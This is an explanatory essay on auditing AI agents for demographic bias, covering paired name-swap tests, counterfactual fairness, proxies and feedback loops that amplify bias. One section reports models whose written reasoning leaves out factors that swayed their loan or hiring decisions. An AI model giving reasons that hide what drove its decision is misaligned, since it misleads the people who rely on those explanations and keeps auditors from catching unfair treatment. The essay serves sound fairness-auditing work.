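Suppose an agent decides each of 1,000 refund claims twice, once under a name typical of group A and once under a name typical of group B. It approves 40 claims only under the group A name and 20 only under the group B name, and gives the same answer both times for the other 940. Claims under group A names therefore get 20 more approvals per 1,000, a gap of 2 percentage points.

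If names made no difference, each of the 60 split pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In 60 tosses, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{60}$, or about 7.7. McNemar's test divides the observed difference by that figure. With $b$ pairs approved only under name A and $c$ only under name B,

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{40-20}{\sqrt{60}}\approx 2.6$$

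Chance alone would produce an imbalance this large about one time in 100. In their hiring audit, Gao and colleagues used a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference and would give 2.5 here.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the agent approves about half of all claims, an auditor who compared different customers would need about 8,300 from each group for a 2-percentage-point gap in approval rates to be as convincing as it is in the paired test.

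The same gap can also be weak evidence. If the agent had approved 220 claims only under name A and 200 only under name B, the gap would still be 2 points, but $z$ would be about 1. Random changes in the agent's answers have this effect because they add split pairs in both directions. They make a real gap harder to detect but don't create a false one. They do inflate the flip rate, which is the share of pairs with different answers.

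In Young and Matthews's test, Nemotron 3 Super changed its urgency rating in 43.8 percent of pairs when only the patient's sex differed. This is a worry for any individual patient, although the changes went in each direction almost equally often. DeepSeek V3.1 rated the female version as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the male version, which puts women at a disadvantage as a group.

An auditor who tests many signals also needs a stricter threshold. With 20 harmless signals and the usual 5 percent threshold, one false alarm is likely. The simplest fix, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests.

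### Where the method comes from

Economists and sociologists developed paired tests to study employers. In early versions, they sent pairs of trained actors to apply for jobs, but no two actors are exactly alike, and the actors knew the study's purpose. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used paper résumés instead. They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented applications and assigned the names at random. Applications with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

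They chose first names that were much more common among babies of one race in Massachusetts birth records. They then asked 30 people about each name and dropped the names that didn't clearly suggest a race. Maurice and Jerome failed this check, although both were distinctively African American in the birth records.

An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan usually sent four different résumés to each advertisement and assigned the names at random to even out the differences between résumés. An agent without a memory can't notice the repetition, so it can be given the same résumé twice with only the name changed.

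Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, extended the method to individual companies. They applied for up to 125 jobs at each of 108 companies, in different counties, to distinguish a company's general pattern from one manager's habits. On average, the companies contacted men and women equally often, but some favored men and others favored women. An agent could similarly show no overall gap while favoring one group in warranty claims and the other in late returns, so an auditor should also check each kind of case separately.

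Kline and colleagues think a statistical audit may not be enough on its own to win a discrimination lawsuit, though it can show investigators where to look.

### Counterfactual fairness

Changing a name leaves the rest of the file alone. But if the person had belonged to another group all along, other things in the file might be different too. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, built a stricter standard on this idea. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, with everything that group membership causes changed as well. In symbols, for every decision $y$ and every other group $a'$,

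$$P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a}=y \mid X=x, A=a)=P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'}=y \mid X=x, A=a)$$

$A$ is the person's group, $X$ is everything else in the file, and $\hat{Y}$ is the decision. The left side describes the person as they are, and the right side describes the same person in the other group. To calculate the right side, the auditor needs a causal model like the one in Alvarez and Ruggieri's version of situation testing.

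Kusner and colleagues describe a hypothetical insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer never asks for a name or race, so swapping names would change nothing. But if a customer from that group had belonged to another, they might have bought a blue car and paid less, so the price is not counterfactually fair. In a simple linear version of the example, the insurer can correct this by adding race to its model, which can then separate the taste for red cars from aggressive driving.

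Practices that many people would defend can fail this standard. The phone company in the earlier example, which answered paying customers faster, would fail if belonging to group B made people less likely to pay for the better tier. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that the standard amounts to requiring equal approval rates for all groups. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects that equivalence.

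In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) proposed a standard that allows some effects of group membership. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often because more of them applied to departments that admitted few people. Chiappa and Gillam consider that effect fair, so their standard changes a person's sex only along the causal paths that someone has judged unfair.

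Suppose a university scores applicants, and being a woman lowers the score by 12 points in total through three routes. The figures are invented.

| Route from sex to score | Points lost | Found by a name swap | Unfair under the path-specific standard | Unfair under counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors react to the name | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Referees write cooler letters about women | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
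| Women choose more competitive departments | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 5 | 8 | 12 |

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out that the path-specific standard becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness if every route counts as unfair. Someone has to decide which routes are fair, and a causal model can't determine that.

### Do names signal more than race?

A name can suggest social class as well as race, so an agent that scores "Lakisha" lower may be reacting to assumed income. Bertrand and Mullainathan measured each name's social background by the education of mothers who gave it to their babies, and found little relationship between this measure and the name's callback rate. They studied employers reading résumés, but a language model may have learned different associations.

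An auditor can use many names and test other signals separately. Young and Matthews did this with the two models that most clearly disadvantaged women. When they changed only the stated gender and kept the name, DeepSeek still rated the female version less urgent 1.57 times as often as the male version. Gemini 3 Flash showed an imbalance only when the name changed too. An audit that used only one of these signals could have missed part of the problem.

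### Is race something that can be switched?

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues more fundamentally that changing a person's race can't leave the rest of the person intact, because the history that created racial categories also shaped what a school, an address or a way of dressing means. In her similar example about sex, a man and a woman who apply for a job with identical résumés and skirts differ in more than their sex, because a skirt means something different on a man.

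She still thinks résumé audits can reveal discrimination. But she argues that they do so because most people already agree that applicants with those credentials deserve the same treatment, not because the experiment has isolated the effect of race.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that such experiments change a signal of race rather than anyone's race, so nobody has to imagine how the applicant's life would have gone otherwise. He believes this is compatible with race being a social creation. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) still criticize the common practice of treating the effect of perceived race as the effect of race.

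Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) offer a different reply in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. They give the example of a bird that is trained to peck at anything red and pecks at a crimson object. It pecked because the object was crimson and also because it was red, and both explanations are true at different levels of detail. They similarly treat race as a higher-level description of many social and physical facts. Changing race then means changing some of those facts, and researchers have to state which ones. Different choices can lead to different verdicts on whether discrimination occurred.

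The dispute mainly affects how an auditor chooses cases and describes the result. If a résumé lists Howard University, a historically Black institution, giving it a White-sounding name creates a less typical applicant and may change what the university's name suggests. An auditor can safely report that an agent approved 2 percent fewer claims when they carried names from a particular list, but needs a further argument to attribute that difference to race.

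### Proxies that a name swap misses

Weinberger acknowledges that his reply doesn't cover discrimination through proxies, such as refusing loans in certain neighborhoods. This may be the most serious limitation of using a name swap to test an agent that copies past decisions.

The refund agent that learned from postcodes never saw a customer's name or group, so changing the name never changes its decision and it passes the test. It still approves 65.5 percent of group A's claims and 49.5 percent of group B's, although the claims are equally good.

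Changing the postcode instead would show that the agent relies on it, but the effect on each group also depends on where its members live. So an auditor should compare the groups' results on real, unaltered cases as well as testing what happens when only a person's group is changed.

Passing a swap test after the group has been hidden is especially weak evidence that an agent treats groups equally. When Young and Matthews removed names, ages and genders from the descriptions, Gemini's flip rate fell from 11.7 percent to 0.5 percent, about the level of noise. But the rate had to fall, because very little still distinguished the male and female versions of a patient. The result doesn't show whether the model treats real men and women differently because of other details, such as the medicines they take.

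Swapping only the group can also detect unequal treatment that a comparison of outcomes would miss. DeepSeek's ratings matched later hospital admissions about equally well for men and women, so comparing outcomes would have made it look fair. But it often rated the same patient as less urgent when described as a woman instead of a man.

### Bias that decisions and reasons don't reveal

An agent that passes a test on the right signal may still be easy to push into bias. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, researchers at the Bank of England gave the open model Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. In 12 pairs the model approved only the application with the White-sounding name, and in 10 it approved only the one with the Black-sounding name, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

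The researchers then measured how the model's internal activity differed between the two versions of each application, and averaged the difference over all the pairs. Adding large multiples of this average difference to the model's middle layers turned nearly all of the approved White-named applications in a sample into refusals. Adding differences in activity between two names typical of the same race had much less effect, so disturbing the model did not by itself explain the result. Trying to turn refusals into approvals hardly worked. In another model, Qwen2.5, the intervention worked best on approved applications with Black-sounding names.

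The researchers used up to 40 times the average difference, far more than a name would produce. The experiment therefore shows that Gemma contains racial information that can change its decisions, but not that it uses this information in normal operation.

They also found easier ways to bring out the bias. In one test, they gave Gemma a prompt, written by another language model, with instructions to favor applicants with "social credibility" and to consider names and regional markers. The prompt never mentioned race, but Gemma approved 37.6 percent of White-named applicants and 10 percent of Black-named ones. Fine-tuning 5,888 of the model's 12 billion parameters also produced a consistent bias and cost less than a dollar. In the fine-tuning test, the researchers deliberately trained the model to refuse Black-named applicants, whereas a company's log would usually contain a weaker pattern.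 Even so, either a changed prompt or fine-tuning can make an earlier audit out of date.

Testers can also look for bias in the agent's explanation of its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, searching for factors that changed a model's decisions but did not appear as justifications in its written reasoning.

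Their software has a language model read 30 cases and suggest features that might affect the decisions. It then writes versions of each case with and without a feature and uses McNemar's test to check whether the feature changes the decisions. For pairs that received different decisions, another model checks whether the reasoning cites the feature. The software reports a feature as a hidden bias if its effect is statistically significant and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30 percent of those pairs.

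Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the split pairs. In one pair, it treated the applicant's debt as a decisive problem in one version, but decided that good credit outweighed the same level of debt in the other. An auditor who read only one of the two explanations would have found nothing odd.

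The search also found features an auditor might not have thought to test. For example, two Gemma models approved formally written loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones.

To check the software, Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to apply certain biases without mentioning them. The software found 85 percent of these and always got their direction right. But it can't find a bias that the first language model doesn't suggest. Rewriting a case can also change more than intended, and the researchers dropped 42 percent of the suggested features to reduce this problem.

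### Testing everything an agent does

A support agent may ask questions, request documents, wait, or pass a case to someone else before it decides. A test that covers only the final decision can miss unequal treatment in these earlier steps.

Suppose an agent asks 10 percent of customers for extra photographs when they have a name typical of group A, and 40 percent when the same customers have a name typical of group B. A quarter of the people it asks give up. The agent approves 80 percent of the remaining claims, whatever the name. The final step looks fair, but 78 percent of customers get a refund with a group A name and 72 percent with a group B name.

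An auditor should run the whole task twice, changing only the person's group, in a copy of the company's systems where no real money moves, and record every request, delay, transfer and refund. For amounts such as hours of waiting, the auditor can calculate the difference within each pair of runs, then divide the average difference by its standard error.

The simulated customer has to behave the same way in both runs. If another language model plays the customer, it shouldn't see the name, because it might write differently as DeShawn than as Jake. The auditor also has to clear the agent's memory between runs. Otherwise, an agent that saves its decisions could use its answer from the first run as a precedent in the second.

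In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) found differences in this kind of intermediate choice. They had language models act as people from different groups in everyday situations, such as choosing whether to reserve a childcare place through a website or by texting the provider. In 20 such situations, models playing Native Americans and Pacific Islanders chose the formal channel 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for models playing White, Black and Asian people.

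The researchers searched for situations where differences appeared and kept the 506 they found, so that number is weak evidence of how common such differences are. The models also played members of these groups rather than serving them. But the researchers' categories, which include whether an agent follows a rule or works around it, would suit an audit of refunds.

If an agent looks up precedents, the auditor should vary them separately from the name and postcode. Suppose the search returns one set of past cases for the claim with A's name and postcode, and another for the claim with B's. The auditor can then test each version of the claim with each set of cases. The table shows invented approval rates.

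| Version of the claim | With precedents found for A | With precedents found for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 52% |
| B | 59% | 51% |

If the auditor keeps the same precedents in both runs, the gap is only 1 point. In real use, the search runs again for each customer, and the gap is 9 points. The change in precedents accounts for the other 8 points, so the company would need to fix the search. The auditor can also keep the precedents but reverse their decisions, as Yao and colleagues did, to see how heavily the agent relies on past decisions.

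### Comparing the staff and the agent on the same cases

Swapping only a person's group can show that an agent is biased, but not whether it learned the bias from the staff. To find that out, the auditor needs to have the staff, the trained agent and the original language model all decide the same cases, as in the comparison outlined for customer support.

Before training, the company should set aside some cases from the log, including refusals. The auditor then cuts off each file just before the staff's decision, since later entries could reveal it.

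Suppose the auditor has 1,000 claims from each group. In group A, the agent approves 50 claims that the staff refused and refuses 70 that the staff approved, so its approval rate is 2 percentage points lower than theirs. In group B, it approves 80 that the staff refused and refuses 40 that they approved, so its rate is 4 points higher. If the staff favored group A by 25 points, the agent favors it by 19. This 6-point change has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

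If the original model had no gap on these cases, the training probably introduced the remaining 19 points. That still wouldn't show the staff had been unfair, because they may have relied on something missing from the file, such as a receipt.

The company can check for this by running a name swap on the staff too. It would mix altered claims into their ordinary work and make sure no clerk saw both versions of a claim. This test is less sensitive than the one on the agent, because different clerks judge the two versions. Detecting a 2-point gap would again take thousands of claims. But if names alone caused a gap as large as the refund clerks' 25 points, about 60 claims under each name would give the company an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

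## Do agents amplify the disparities they copy?

An agent amplifies a disparity if the gap between groups is larger in its decisions than in the human decisions it learned from, measured on the same cases. If the staff approved shares $s_A$ and $s_B$ of the two groups' claims, and the agent approves shares $a_A$ and $a_B$, then

$$\text{amplification} = (a_A - a_B) - (s_A - s_B)$$

An agent with a 19-point gap that learned from staff with a 25-point gap scores −6, a reduction. A company should look at both gaps as well as the difference between them, because an agent that favored group B by 30 points would score −55, which looks like a much larger reduction even though the agent's gap is wider than the staff's.

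The comparison has to use the same cases because a gap can change when the customers change. If customers in group B at the phone company began buying the faster tier as often as those in group A, the disparity in fast replies would disappear even though the company had not changed how it treats people.

### Choosing the likeliest action

The refund agent in the earlier example reproduced the staff's gap because it sampled its decisions, approving a random 70 percent of group A's claims and 45 percent of group B's. Many systems instead take whichever action is more likely. Such an agent approves every claim from group A, since 70 percent is more than half, and refuses every claim from group B, which widens the gap from 25 points to 100. The agent has learned the staff's approval rates exactly, and the extra 75 points come from how the company turns those probabilities into decisions.

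Hiding the customer's group from the agent doesn't prevent this. An agent that sees only the postcode learns approval rates of 67.5 and 47.5 percent for the two postcodes. If it always picks the more likely decision, it approves everyone in the first postcode and refuses everyone in the second. It then approves 90 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B, a gap of 80 points. The same agent had a gap of 16 points when it sampled its decisions at the learned rates.

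Taking the likelier action can also remove a gap. If the staff had approved 80 percent of group A's claims and 60 percent of group B's, the agent would approve every claim. With rates of 40 and 15 percent, it would refuse every claim. The gap disappears when both rates are on the same side of 50 percent and widens to 100 percentage points when they are on opposite sides.

A retailer would soon notice an agent that paid every claim, though, and might tell it to approve only the most promising 70 percent, the share the staff used to pay. The agent would then approve all of group A's claims and fill the remaining places with 40 percent of group B's. The gap would be 60 points, compared with 20 for the staff. So a fixed budget or number of interviews can bring the amplification back even when both groups' rates are above one half.

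Real files usually contain more information than a postcode, which limits the effect to borderline cases. In the next example, each group's claims are one-third strong, one-third borderline and one-third weak, and the agent sees each claim's group and strength.

| Claims | Staff approve A | Staff approve B | Agent approves A | Agent approves B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
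| Borderline | 60% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| Weak | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 55% | 45% | 67% | 33% |

The agent removes the staff's unequal treatment of strong claims but widens the gap on borderline claims from 20 points to 100. The overall gap rises from 10 points to 33.

Language models can also fall between sampling and always choosing the likeliest answer. Developers control this with a setting called temperature, $T$. For a yes-or-no decision, a model that has learned a probability $p$ of approval will approve with probability

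$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1 the model samples from what it learned, and as the temperature approaches 0 it always picks the likelier answer.

| Temperature | Gap if staff approved 70% and 45% | Gap if staff approved 80% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 points | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 44 points | 25 points |
| 0.2 | 72 points | 12 points |
| Near 0 | 100 points | 0 points |

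In the last column the gap grows before it vanishes, so a small change in temperature, a setting few people would connect with fairness, can widen or narrow the gap. The formula applies to an agent that answers in one word. If the model writes out its reasoning first, temperature affects every word of that reasoning, and its effect on the final decision is harder to predict.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates the mechanism with photographs of female healthcare workers who could be either nurses or doctors. If two-thirds of them are nurses and nothing in the pictures tells them apart, the most accurate classifier labels them all nurses. Something similar happens with real photographs. In one collection, people had labeled the person in 67 percent of cooking pictures as female, and a model trained on those labels did so for 84 percent. Across activities where between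 60 and 80 percent of the labels were female, the average female share rose from about 70 percent in the labels to about 90 percent in the model's predictions. For activities that mostly showed men, the predictions were more male than the labels. The labels came from real people, but describing a photograph is a very different task from deciding a claim.

### Noisy staff and consistent staff

How much a model exaggerates people's bias depends on how erratic their decisions were. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their 5,000 answers classified 65 percent of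 new arrays as "more sad".

The researchers then trained the model on labels they had made themselves, with the same small bias toward "sad" but very different amounts of noise.

| Labels used in training | How often the labels were correct | Lean toward "sad" in the labels | Lean in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, with 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
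| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers with a slight lean | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

With nearly correct labels, the model reproduced their bias toward "sad" without amplifying it. When the labels were random, the faces didn't help predict them, so the model's best guess was always "sad".

If refund clerks treat group B slightly worse but otherwise decide consistently, an agent trained on their decisions will have about the same bias. If the clerks' bias is equally small but their decisions are erratic, the agent could be much more biased, because more claims will have close to a 50 percent chance of approval. Cowgill's argument that noise can help a model correct a recruiter's bias applies when the records include outcomes and the disfavored candidates are better, so it doesn't apply to a log that contains only decisions.

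Some models that always choose the likeliest label still behave as if they were sampling. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to how closely the models fit their training data. An agent that has memorized every old claim tends to decide a new claim the same way as the old one it most resembles. If 70 percent of group A's old claims were approved, roughly 70 percent of its new ones will be too. They saw proportions stay stable in this way in an image classifier trained on a collection in which half the pictures were dogs.

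### The loss of second chances

An agent can leave the gap in individual decisions unchanged and still make things worse for the people it refuses. Human staff differ, so a refused customer can call again and may reach someone more generous. Suppose every clerk approves 70 percent of group A's claims and 45 percent of group B's, and each new clerk decides afresh. An agent that approves the same shares but gives each customer the same answer every time removes the benefit of calling again.

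| Calls the customer is willing to make | A paid by clerks | B paid by clerks | Gap with clerks | Gap with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% | 25 points | 25 points |
| 2 | 91% | 70% | 21 points | 25 points |
| 3 | 97% | 83% | 14 points | 25 points |

On the first call, the agent does not amplify the disparity at all. But the gap in who eventually gets paid is 11 points wider than it was with the clerks, and 55 percent of group B never get their money, compared with 17 percent before. The example makes the clerks look better than they would in practice, where a clerk can often see that a colleague refused the claim, and where calling back achieves less if all the clerks dislike the same customers.

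*Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?* (Khan, 2023) analyzes a related effect in lending. A loan officer sees each applicant's predicted risk of default and refuses white applicants whose predicted risk is above a cutoff $\lambda$. For minority applicants, the officer adds a penalty $\mu$ to the predicted risk, which lowers their effective cutoff to $\lambda - \mu$. The prediction is unbiased but noisy.

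Suppose the cutoff is 50 percent, a 10-point penalty lowers it to 40 percent for minority applicants, and an applicant's true risk is 45 percent. With perfect predictions, the officer would lend to this person if white and refuse if not. Noise gives the minority applicant a chance, because the prediction sometimes falls below 40 percent by luck. Khan describes such applicants as "saved by randomness". If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, the officer approves 31 percent of minority applicants with this risk and 69 percent of white ones. If better software halves the noise, the figures become 16 and 84 percent. The gap grows from 38 points to 68, although the officer is no more prejudiced than before and the software is unbiased.

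For safer applicants, less noise narrows the gap. At a true risk of 25 percent, halving the noise shrinks it from about 6 points to almost nothing, because an unlucky prediction no longer pushes minority applicants over their lower cutoff. Khan finds that the overall gap can rise, fall or stay about the same, and that a rise is more likely when many applicants have a risk between the two cutoffs. The result is purely theoretical and assumes that officers don't change their penalty when the software improves. Khan's model also leaves the bias with the officer, whereas a cloned agent contains it, but in both cases less noise removes the chance errors that used to get some people approved.

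### When every employer uses a similar model

A job applicant rejected by one employer can apply to others, but if those employers all use similar models, they may all reject the applicant too. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) measured how often this might happen with ten open models from different companies. Each model read a job vacancy and two candidate profiles and chose one candidate to call back. The researchers built 760 such comparisons, covering 76 occupations, from statistics on real vacancies and careers. In each comparison, they varied one candidate's race, sex and age across eight combinations and asked each model to choose 20 times per combination.

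A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. The models excluded 5.6 percent of candidates before post-training and 17.3 percent afterwards. For comparison, ten models that flipped independent coins would exclude about 1 percent, and ten that always agreed would exclude about half.

Most of the increase came from models agreeing about qualifications, which is partly good news, since post-training made them better at spotting the stronger candidate. Shared bias also affected who was excluded. Across the eight combinations, exclusion rates ranged from 2.9 to 8.3 percent before post-training and from 12.2 to 21.7 percent after it. The gap between the best-off and worst-off groups therefore grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, although the ratio between their rates fell from almost three to less than two. Age mattered most,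 with the models excluding 20.1 percent of older candidates and 14.5 percent of younger ones.

None of these models had learned from an employer's decisions, so the experiment doesn't measure whether models amplify an employer's past practice. Kline and colleagues found that companies differ in whom they favor, so models fine-tuned on each employer's own recruiting choices might disagree more than these did. An applicant would then face different biases at different employers and be less likely to be shut out everywhere.

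### Retraining on the agent's own decisions

Once an agent is running, its decisions go into the log, and the company may train the next version on them. Suppose the retailer runs its refund agent at a temperature of 0.5 and later retrains it on a log where staff made half the decisions and the agent made the other half.

| Decisions | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
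| Staff | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Agent trained on the staff | 84% | 40% | 44 points |
| Mixed log | 77% | 43% | 35 points |
| Agent trained on the mixed log | 92% | 35% | 57 points |

If the company had retrained on the agent's decisions alone, the gap would have reached 66 points. Retraining widens the gap by repeating the exaggeration the agent adds. An agent that samples at a temperature of 1 adds none, so its gap would stay at about 25 points however often the company retrained it.

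Taori and Hashimoto prove a general version of this. Suppose people label $m$ new cases in each round and the model labels $k$. Let $\delta$ be the most by which a newly trained model's bias can differ from the bias in its training data. Then, however many rounds there are,

$$\text{amplification} \leq \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

With a $\delta$ of 3 points, the limit is 6 points if people decide half of the new cases and 15 if they decide a fifth. If people decide none, there is no limit. The theorem applies only if $\delta$ holds for any set of labels on the same kind of cases and doesn't grow as the data grow. The limit is also useless for a model that exaggerates a lot from the start. If people decided half of the new cases, a refund agent with a $\delta$ of 75 points would have a limit of 150 points, but a gap can't exceed 100.

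The experiments match the theory fairly well. In the photographs, the share of people whom the model labeled female in mostly female activities started at about 90 percent. After 16 rounds, it reached 97 percent when the model supplied four-fifths of the new labels and 95 percent when it supplied half. In the pictures of dogs, where the model behaved like a sampler, the share labeled as dogs rose by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds in the worse case. The classifier also became more accurate as its data grew, so a company tracking only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

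They also had a small language model complete sentences and trained later versions on the results. When the model sampled its text, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitiveness, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the theorem's estimated limit. But the search also made the model's text less toxic than its training data, so the exaggeration can also be beneficial.

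The same thing may happen to social bias in language models. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot state in the title of a 2024 paper, cited in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), that training on synthetic data amplifies bias. Results from other experiments are more mixed.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a very small model on about 28,000 real professional biographies, then retrained it for five rounds on biographies it had written itself. After each round they asked it to identify the professions of real people and measured how much its success rate differed between men and women. When the model wrote each biography by continuing the opening words of a real one, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. The score had already reached 15.8 after one round, while the model's result on a general knowledge test had barely changed.

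When the model instead wrote new biographies after reading three real examples, the score rose to 18.8 in two rounds and then fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. That fall is poor evidence of fairness, because a model that is losing the ability to tell professions apart has less room to do so unequally. By the fifth round, the model's accuracy at identifying professions had dropped from 80 to 72 percent, and its score on the knowledge test was about what guessing would produce.

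Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, used a larger Llama model and mixed generated biographies with real ones in equal parts. Over several rounds, the salaries the model recommended rose for men and fell for women. A single large run with GPT-4o-mini instead raised women's recommended salaries and lowered men's. Li and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's post-training had already biased the model toward women and that the generated data strengthened this bias.

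Both language-model studies used biographies rather than records of decisions. They support the idea that a model's leanings can become stronger when it is trained on its own output, but a company can't use the studies to estimate how fast a gap in refunds would grow.

### Stored decisions and memory

An agent that looks up precedents can start using its own decisions as precedents without any retraining. The earlier experiment with precedents suggests that this would shrink a gap rather than widen it. By the rough estimate from Yao and colleagues' results, precedents with the staff's 25-point gap would produce a gap of about 10 points on close calls. Once the agent's own decisions had replaced the staff's as precedents, the gap would shrink in the same proportion with each round, to about 4 points and then to about 2.

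The gap would grow only if a one-point difference in the precedents produced a difference of more than one point in the decisions. That could happen if the agent followed the majority of the precedents it found. An agent could also have a bias of its own, which the stored decisions would keep adding to. The gap fades only on average across many claims, so a customer whose own old refusal keeps turning up in the search doesn't benefit.

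Free-text memory can build up a bias in a different way. Users in the experiment by Ma and colleagues slipped prejudiced stories into ordinary questions, and the size of the effect depended heavily on the model and the memory software. The researchers measured the spread of the agents' average scores for different groups on a 100-point scale. When 30 percent of the questions carried a story, the spread for DeepSeek-V3.1 grew over 80 turns by 5.7 points with one memory system and 1.7 with another. For Claude Haiku 3, the increases ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points. A small Llama model was less affected by the stories than larger open models were, possibly because it made less use of what it retrieved.

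However, the bias accumulated from outside the agents. The researchers deliberately kept the agents' test decisions out of memory, so no agent could learn from its own earlier judgments. Stories about older people being slow increased age bias but often reduced other biases, perhaps because they made the agents focus on efficiency.

### Staff who follow the agent

People who work with a biased model may start to decide differently, although the theorem about retraining assumes they won't. In the second half of the experiment with faces, Glickman and Sharot had new participants judge each array, see the biased model's answer, and decide whether to change their own. When the two answers differed, participants switched 33 percent of the time. More importantly, their initial answers also shifted, even though they gave each one before seeing the model's. Those initial answers were "more sad" 49.9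 percent of the time before participants worked with the model, 56.3 percent on average while they worked with it, and 61.4 percent by the last block of trials.

People who worked with other people's answers showed no such drift, partly because those answers were less biased and partly because they were labeled as human. When the researchers presented the model as a human, participants changed their answers after only 17 percent of disagreements, and their bias increased less. When the researchers presented human answers as coming from an AI, participants changed theirs 32 percent of the time.

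Accurate advice also has this effect. In a separate task, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm improved their estimates about as much as working with a biased one skewed them, but they believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) studied résumé screening, which is closer to how people are judged in an office than rating blurry crowds of faces is. It analyzed 1,526 scenarios in which 528 online participants screened candidates for 16 occupations. Each scenario had five male candidates. Two White and two non-White candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Participants had four minutes to pick three. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, choosing in advance how biased they would be. The table shows the results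 for high-status jobs.

| AI's recommendations | Recommendations favoring White candidates | Scenarios in which people picked more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favor White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favor non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People matched the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and showed slightly less of it when it was extreme. This held for bias in either direction. Even those who rated the AI's advice as poor followed it to some extent.

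The 90 percent figure makes the effect look larger than it was. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other, so even a slight preference counted as favoring a group. White candidates' share of all shortlist places rose from about half to about 63 percent when the AI recommended only White candidates. That is still a large shift for advice that favored one group when the résumés were equally good. The participants were also not professional recruiters and had nothing at stake, though some had hired people before. But in Cowgill's field experiment, professional screeners also agreed with the algorithm much more often once they knew its choice.

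Amplification is hard to measure when staff defer to the agent. If clerks approve an agent's recommendations, the company's log will record the results as staff decisions. The agent's amplification will look close to zero when compared with those decisions, because the clerks mostly did what it recommended. The next agent trained on the log will then learn partly from the old agent's recommendations, labeled as human decisions. To measure amplification, the company needs decisions that staff made before the agent arrived or without seeing its advice.

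### Comparisons with real people and real records

Studies that find language models more biased than people don't necessarily show amplification either. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compared five models with 1,000 people on invented situations that required trust, such as deciding how much to lend a business owner or how long to leave children with a babysitter. The models reacted more strongly to age, sex and religion than the people did, mainly when money was involved. Most models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to an otherwise similar woman. They showed few such differences when choosing a babysitter or trip guide, or when rating a manager.

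The models had not learned from those 1,000 people, so the comparison does not show where the stronger effects came from. Each model also gave about 1,700 answers per scenario, while only about 200 people answered each one. That difference alone would make the uncertainty about any human bias roughly three times as large as for a model's, and people's answers were also much noisier. A human bias of the same size could easily have gone undetected.

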